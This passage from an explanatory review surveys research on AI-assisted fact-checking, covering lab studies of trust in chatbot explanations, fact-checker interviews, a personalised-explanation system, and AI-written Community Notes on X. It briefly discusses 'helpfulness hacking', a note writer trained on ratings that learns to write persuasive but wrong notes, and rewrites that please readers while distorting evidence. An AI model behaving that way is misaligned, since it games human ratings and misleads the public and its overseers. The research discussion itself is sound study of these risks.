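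The researchers also gave the chatbot a political slant. One version searched only left-leaning outlets such as *Mother Jones* and the other only right-leaning ones such as *Breitbart*, and each had instructions to reflect that outlook. Trust still rose for true headlines and fell for false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the reader's. The slant mattered only for true headlines far from the reader's own politics, where trust rose less if the chatbot's politics were also far from the reader's.

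This is a better result than ChatGPT achieved in 2023, most likely because of a stronger model and web search, which lets a system confirm recent true stories. The study designs also differ. Here the same people rated each headline before and after using the chatbot, so some may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. The earlier danger also remained, since trust changed even when the chatbot was wrong or inconclusive.

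Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) again found a trade-off between speed and safety in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest, and the third had a language model's explanation.

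| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it and the 30% error rate. Overall accuracy doesn't show the problem, because people with explanations accepted nearly every right answer, which made up for most of the wrong ones they accepted. The paragraphs would be much more useful than the explanations to someone who checks AI output to find its errors.

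Two features of the design probably made the explanations look worse. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and say whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to trust what was often a one-sided defence. They also had no access to the article. The experiment is a fair test of systems that choose a verdict and then explain it, but a less fair test of systems that look for errors.

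Explanations can also help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations by a language model got 72.5% right and recovered from the model's errors more often.

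A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. A reader who sees only an explanation of a factual claim has to trust the facts the explanation gives. If that is right, explanations should do less harm when readers can easily check the evidence.

### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims each. Every claim came with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Both explanations quoted the documents. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

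| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so explanations didn't measurably increase over-reliance. Explanations did make people read less of the evidence. Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier studies that linked to outside web pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

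Easy access to evidence can't fully explain the better result, because Si and colleagues' combined group also had the evidence on screen and still did badly with wrong explanations. That group had ten paragraphs to search, while these participants had two documents and explanations that pointed to specific passages. These participants could also ask for more research instead of calling a claim true or false, which made it easier to reject a doubtful verdict. People who know they are in a study and have five minutes for each claim also probably read more carefully than someone scrolling on a phone.

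The researchers removed the names of the sources so that familiar brands wouldn't influence participants. Participants still tried to guess the quality of each source, and some took statistics as a sign of reliability, so a document with invented numbers might have seemed reliable to them.

McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State had 477 people test what they were told was a health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found its answers more credible when it wrote in a more conversational style.

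The researchers also varied how people could check an answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and some had neither. Trust fell only among those who clicked, so the icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the people given the optional button clicked it. They may have been more suspicious from the start, which would make the optional button look more effective than it is. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether checking also lowers trust in true answers.

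### What professional fact-checkers ask for

The participants in these experiments were mostly members of the public, and professionals may have different needs. In a 2025 paper on fact-checkers' requirements, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped laypeople recognise false information but did not help journalists.

Researchers interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists in the summer of 2024 to find out what would help. The five women and five men worked in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas and had between two and twelve years' experience. The sample is small, all the interviews were in English, and people's accounts of their own work can be incomplete. But no new themes came up in the later interviews, and the ten largely agreed on the main points.

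Above all, the fact-checkers wanted steps that somebody else could repeat. A Polish fact-checker described telling readers which website to open, which database to search and which page to turn to. Some avoid paid software because readers couldn't use it to repeat the check. They also wanted an automated system to show which sources it had searched, with what terms, and why it had kept some results and not others. An American journalist recalled a tool whose makers explained it with a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She appreciated the openness but couldn't use the paper. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a year of someone's tweets and filtered them by certain keywords.

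They also wanted named sources, and primary ones wherever possible, such as court records, official statistics or the original video. One avoided citing news reports because they add interpretation. Most automated systems fit these preferences poorly because they rely on Wikipedia, news articles and other secondary sources.

Certainty scores were not much use to them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers. The explanations of uncertainty in the 2026 experiment were an attempt to give such reasons, but they described conflicts between passages and left out the reliability of the source. They confused some readers and did not clearly reduce over-reliance.

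When documents don't settle a claim, fact-checkers phone an official or an academic, so a verdict of "not enough information" is more useful to them if the system names the missing fact. For the claim about Marsh Lane Library, a journalist who read "no source gives the opening date" would know what to ask the council.

They disagreed about how closely an explanation has to match what the software did. Some would accept clues that are easy to show readers, even if the tool works differently inside. One worried that a system might make up the method it reports. The search agents of 2026 make part of this easier, because a program can record the queries they ran and the pages they opened. The agent can't make up this log afterward, but the log doesn't show whether the verdict depended on what the agent found.

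### One verdict rewritten for different readers

Fact-checkers said in interviews that they can't know how much their readers already understand, so they write for people with little background knowledge. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this compromise by rewriting a finished explanation for each reader without changing the verdict. Their system, PERPL, receives the claim, the verdict, the evidence, the original explanation and a profile of the reader. The profile covers age, education, news habits and ways of thinking, such as a preference for intuition or deliberation.

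To create training data, a large model first writes four versions of each explanation. One states the verdict first with the shortest sufficient support, one is organised around the evidence, one around the reasoning, and one uses plain language. A second model then checks the fidelity of each version by asking three questions:

- Does it keep the meaning of the verdict?
- Does the evidence support its factual claims?
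- Does it avoid overstating what the evidence establishes?

The first model gets two chances to correct a version that fails, and the researchers discard the claim if any version still fails.

Next, a language model simulating the reader picks its favourite of the four versions. It sees them in four different orders, and a choice counts only if it is the same at least three times, because such models tend to favour certain positions. The researchers look for pairs of simulated readers who prefer opposite versions of the same explanation, because a version that everyone likes gives little information about individual readers. They train a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on these readers' choices. In a final stage, the small model writes new versions and learns from the ones that the simulated readers prefer.

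Wen and colleagues tested rewritten explanations for 271 claims, with ten reader profiles per claim. Three models judged the fidelity of every rewrite by majority vote. Each model also took the role of the reader and compared the rewrite with the original explanation.

| Rewriter | Passed the fidelity check | Preferred to the original (Qwen / GPT / GLM as reader) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B before training | 74.0% | 70% / 70% / 67% |
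| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.2% | 86% / 83% / 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.6% | 74% / 92% / 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 78% / 97% / 82% |
| PERPL | 95.8% | 90% / 95% / 85% |

Two of the three simulated readers liked Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites more often than GPT-6 Astra's, although about one in six of Claude's failed the fidelity check and fewer than one in a hundred of Astra's did. PERPL's training showed a milder conflict between preference and fidelity. In a separate comparison, its final stage raised the share of rewrites that the simulated reader preferred from 83% to 90% but lowered the share that passed the fidelity check from 95.4% to 93.3%, a loss that a developer measuring only preference would miss.

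About 115 of PERPL's 2,710 rewrites failed the fidelity check, a pass rate of 95.8%. On a fact-checking site, each failure would put a distorted explanation under a correct verdict, and only readers with that profile would see it. Editors can't review a different explanation for every reader, as they can a single public one. A site could run the fidelity check on each rewrite before publication and show the original explanation if the rewrite fails, but the check is itself a language model and will miss some errors.

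The readers in this study were all simulated by models, which predicted what a certain kind of person would prefer. This measures plausibility, but it doesn't show whether real people would understand the evidence better or judge claims more accurately. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence from real people. Participants who received personalised replies from a chatbot moved their beliefs towards the truth by 0.35 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The gain may have come from having a chatbot at all, rather than from the personalisation.

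Personalisation is riskier when the verdict is wrong. PERPL takes the verdict as given, and the fidelity check tests whether a rewrite preserves it. A mistaken verdict could therefore reach each reader in the form they find most convincing. Liao and Sundar's participants found false health advice more credible when only its style had changed, and a style tailored to each reader could well have a stronger effect.

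## Community Notes: AI-written fact-checks on a live platform

Through Community Notes, users of the social network X judge fact-checks during ordinary use, whereas participants in laboratory experiments know they are in a study and researchers choose what they see. Language models now write a large share of these fact-checks. An enrolled user can propose a short note under a misleading post, with a link to a source, and other enrolled users rate it. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

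### How X decides which notes to show

Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". A simple average would let the larger political camp decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, describe a "bridging" algorithm that avoids this. It predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n*, where 1 is helpful and 0 is not:

$$\hat{r}_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u\cdot f_n$$

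Here μ is how generous raters are overall, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, and the note's slant, *f*ₙ, are single numbers that the algorithm learns from rating patterns alone. In practice they line up with left and right, and their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness that neither generosity nor shared politics explains. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

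Here is an invented example with μ = 0.2 and raters of average generosity (*i*ᵤ = 0):

| Note | Slant | Helpfulness score | Rating from a viewpoint of −0.8 | Rating from a viewpoint of +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If nine in ten raters hold the +0.8 viewpoint, note A has a higher average rating than note B (0.72 against 0.70), but the algorithm still shows only note B.

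To find all these numbers, the algorithm minimises its prediction errors plus a penalty for large values:

$$\sum e^2+0.15\,(\mu^2+i_n^2+i_u^2)+0.03\,(f_n^2+f_u^2)$$

Here *e* is the difference between the actual and predicted rating. The penalty is five times as heavy on generosity and helpfulness as on viewpoint and slant, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. The penalty also keeps a note's score near zero until the note has enough ratings, even if the early ones are all good.

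In the survey that Wojcik and colleagues used to choose the algorithm, people who saw the notes it selected were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes selected by a large majority vote, the figure was 22%. In a later survey with new notes, the algorithm's figure was 26%, which is probably more accurate because those notes weren't used to choose the algorithm.

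### How AI writers earn a place

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025). The design follows a proposal in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* by Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X. AI systems may write notes, but only people may rate them. Li and colleagues argue that the public trusts notes because of who rates them, regardless of who writes them.

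Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) set out the admission rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs the programme. A new AI writer first submits 50 trial notes on posts that users have flagged. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a harassment filter. A small model called ClaimOpinion must also predict that raters will find enough of them relevant and free of opinion. After admission, a writer's daily limit depends on the share of its notes that X shows minus the share that raters reject. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

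None of these tests compares a note with the page it links to. On the submission form in X's developer documentation, the note writer itself marks whether its sources are trustworthy.

### Li and Bakker's field study

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each flagged post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It rejected 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% because the evidence was insufficient. For the rest, GPT-5-mini drafted a note, and software checked its links, length and ClaimOpinion score. The writer's input never included other people's notes on the post.

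The AI system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Together, these notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. On a scale that counts "somewhat helpful" as half, a centrist rater gave human notes about 0.79 on average and AI notes about 0.10 more.

The advantage of AI notes shrinks towards both political extremes, but much faster on the right. When Li and Bakker sorted the raters into three groups, the estimated advantage was 9.8 points among neutral raters, 9.5 among left-leaning ones and only 1.2 among right-leaning ones. Their main model, which treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, implies that raters far enough to the right prefer human notes. The raw averages support Li and Bakker's conclusion that AI notes do better across the political spectrum, but an advantage of about one point on the right is weak evidence for it, especially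 in a system that requires agreement from both sides.

The AI writer did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, for which good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which it had no special tools to detect. Raters could see that a computer had written the notes, which may have made some raters harsher or more lenient.

### Why X showed fewer of the AI notes

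Although the AI notes had better ratings, X showed 13.07% of them and 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came first. Earlier notes are visible for longer, and the median human note collected 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the median AI note. The algorithm then lowered the scores of notes with few ratings.

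To make a fairer comparison, they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, and ran X's algorithm again. The average helpfulness score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold for display was reached by 2.40% of AI notes and 1.89% of human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two tied in 71.0% of comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note in 13.2%. The timing account therefore explains why good ratings did not lead to more visible notes, but the study doesn't establish that X would have shown more AI notes than human ones if both had arrived together.

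*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found the opposite across all AI writers. X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. The human figure is half of Li and Bakker's, most likely because they counted only human notes on posts that their AI writer had also chosen. R Street counted human notes on all posts, including obscure ones that few people would rate. Its comparison therefore favours AI writers, which work from a list of posts that users have already flagged.

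### From a tenth of visible notes to half

In autumn 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes, the news site Indicator reported.

The largest AI writer is SpaceXAI's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. It must follow the same rules as outside writers, but it works from larger lists of posts that fewer users have flagged, so it can start sooner. On posts where it competed with other writers, its note came first 60% of the time. Its earlier start and above-average rate of shown notes fit Li and Bakker's account, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

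Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X shows per day grew by 86.0% in about a year. Among posts with a visible note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by AI. They take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write their own. If so, some AI notes replaced notes that people would have written. AI notes extended coverage only on posts where nobody would have written one, and the 42% includes both kinds of post. R Street found that people went on writing 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, which is better evidence that AI notes were mostly an addition, at least until March.

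Indicator objects that a project meant to broaden the range of voices now depends on a handful of operators, whose systems determine which topics and languages get attention. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers, as shown by the growing number" on the site. Raters decide which notes appear, but they can choose only among those that people or AI systems have written.

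### Drafts revised after human feedback

In February 2026, X added collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), De, Slaughter and colleagues at the University of Washington analysed all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May.

The most common suggestions disputed a claim (40.1%) or discussed whether the post needed a note at all (21.4%). Only 7.3% criticised the sources, but Grok adopted these most often, in 37.7% of cases. Later versions had higher helpfulness scores than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the threshold for display, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones in the same period. The collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and most people who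 rated a first version did not rate the second. These notes may also cover harder posts, since 76.5% of the posts had no other note.

A smaller sample of 285 revisions showed no sign that raters rewarded better evidence. Suggestions that could be checked, through a link or otherwise, did not raise the helpfulness score more than suggestions that could not, though the sample may be too small to detect a modest effect.

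### What a helpful rating measures

Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings, and Li and Bakker compared the tags on posts that had both kinds of note. The first row below covers ratings of "helpful" or "somewhat helpful", and the other rows cover "not helpful" or "somewhat helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
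| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters thought the AI notes had better sources, but critical raters called them incorrect about as often as they did human notes. The rate of "not needed" ratings was high partly because the AI writer tended to correct jokes and opinions.

A rater can choose "good sources" after seeing that a link leads to Reuters, without opening it. A true note about the opening of Marsh Lane Library could get the tag for linking to the council's website, even if the linked page mentions only the 1936 plans. Li and Bakker also compared the cited websites using published reliability ratings. AI notes scored higher, but a site's rating doesn't measure whether the cited page supports the note. Reliability ratings of the sites that chatbots cite have the same limitation.

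The nearest thing to an audit of source support concerns notes written by people. *Beyond the Crowd* examined health notes in two groups of 634, one that the crowd had rated helpful and one that it had rated not helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) gives these results:

| Crowd's rating | Cited relevant evidence | Also represented it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 89.27% | 75.24% |
| Not helpful | 71.45% | 44.32% |

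A helpful rating is therefore a sign of quality, but about a quarter of the helpful notes failed one of the two checks. In 89 of them, the evidence was relevant but the note misrepresented it. Miller and colleagues cite a more favourable study, in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Both findings can be true, because a note can be accurate even if the source it links to doesn't establish what it says.

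The large studies of AI notes report how people rated them but not how well they match their sources, so it is unclear whether AI notes would do better or worse than the human health notes. The Tow Center found AI drafts that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, and raters kept these from appearing. But enrolled users can see drafts before raters decide whether to approve them. One AI draft wrongly dated a video of a 2025 protest to 2017. Raters never approved it, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that was later removed.

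In their 2025 proposal, Li and colleagues warned of a subtler problem they call "helpfulness hacking". If people rate inaccurate notes as helpful, a system that learns from ratings may become good at writing notes that are persuasive but wrong. Several features of the Community Writer make this a risk. SpaceXAI trained one of its two drafting models on what people had found helpful. A separate model rejects drafts that raters are unlikely to approve, and another deletes published notes that are rated poorly, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers a lot of wasted effort, but it would also remove an accurate note whose first ratings were poor. In laboratory experiments, readers often accepted fluent explanations that were wrong, so human rating is an imperfect safeguard.

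For posts with pictures or video, a model in the Community Writer checks the sources by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph is old, the cited page must contain that photograph. Most claims in plain text have no such check.

*Better with Experience* (2026) uses a stricter standard for health notes. A note counts as helpful only if it meets the length limit, cites relevant evidence, represents that evidence accurately and gives readers useful context, checked in that order. Good writing therefore can't make up for misrepresenting a source. GPT-4.1 judges relevance and accuracy, so its mistakes affect which notes count as helpful.

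### Accurate notes that nobody saw

Ratings can also keep a well-supported note hidden. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before others, and somebody took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt received 21,870 votes across both updates, more than either main rival.

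In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the posts, with links to sources such as the county's official results, but X showed none of them. DiResta argues that when one political side badly wants a claim to be true, its raters can in effect veto the correction. The usual shortage of raters doesn't explain the result, because most of the notes had plenty of ratings. An earlier count suggests a wider problem. According to Fortune (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X had not displayed accurate notes on 209 of 283 misleading election posts.

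X's own collaborative tool made a different mistake about the Los Angeles vote. Its first note cited NBC News and Wikipedia to support the claim that the results showed a batch with no votes for Pratt. The tool had confirmed that the screenshot was real, but not that the count in it was correct. The note became accurate as better information appeared.

*Fact-checking at a crossroads* reports interviews with 29 professional fact-checkers, who valued the speed of AI writers but worried about invented sources and confidently stated errors. Many wanted volunteers, with help from AI, to handle simple, low-stakes claims and professionals to investigate contested ones. Under that arrangement, the Los Angeles claim would have gone to a professional who could check the county's records and publish a correction without waiting for both sides to agree.
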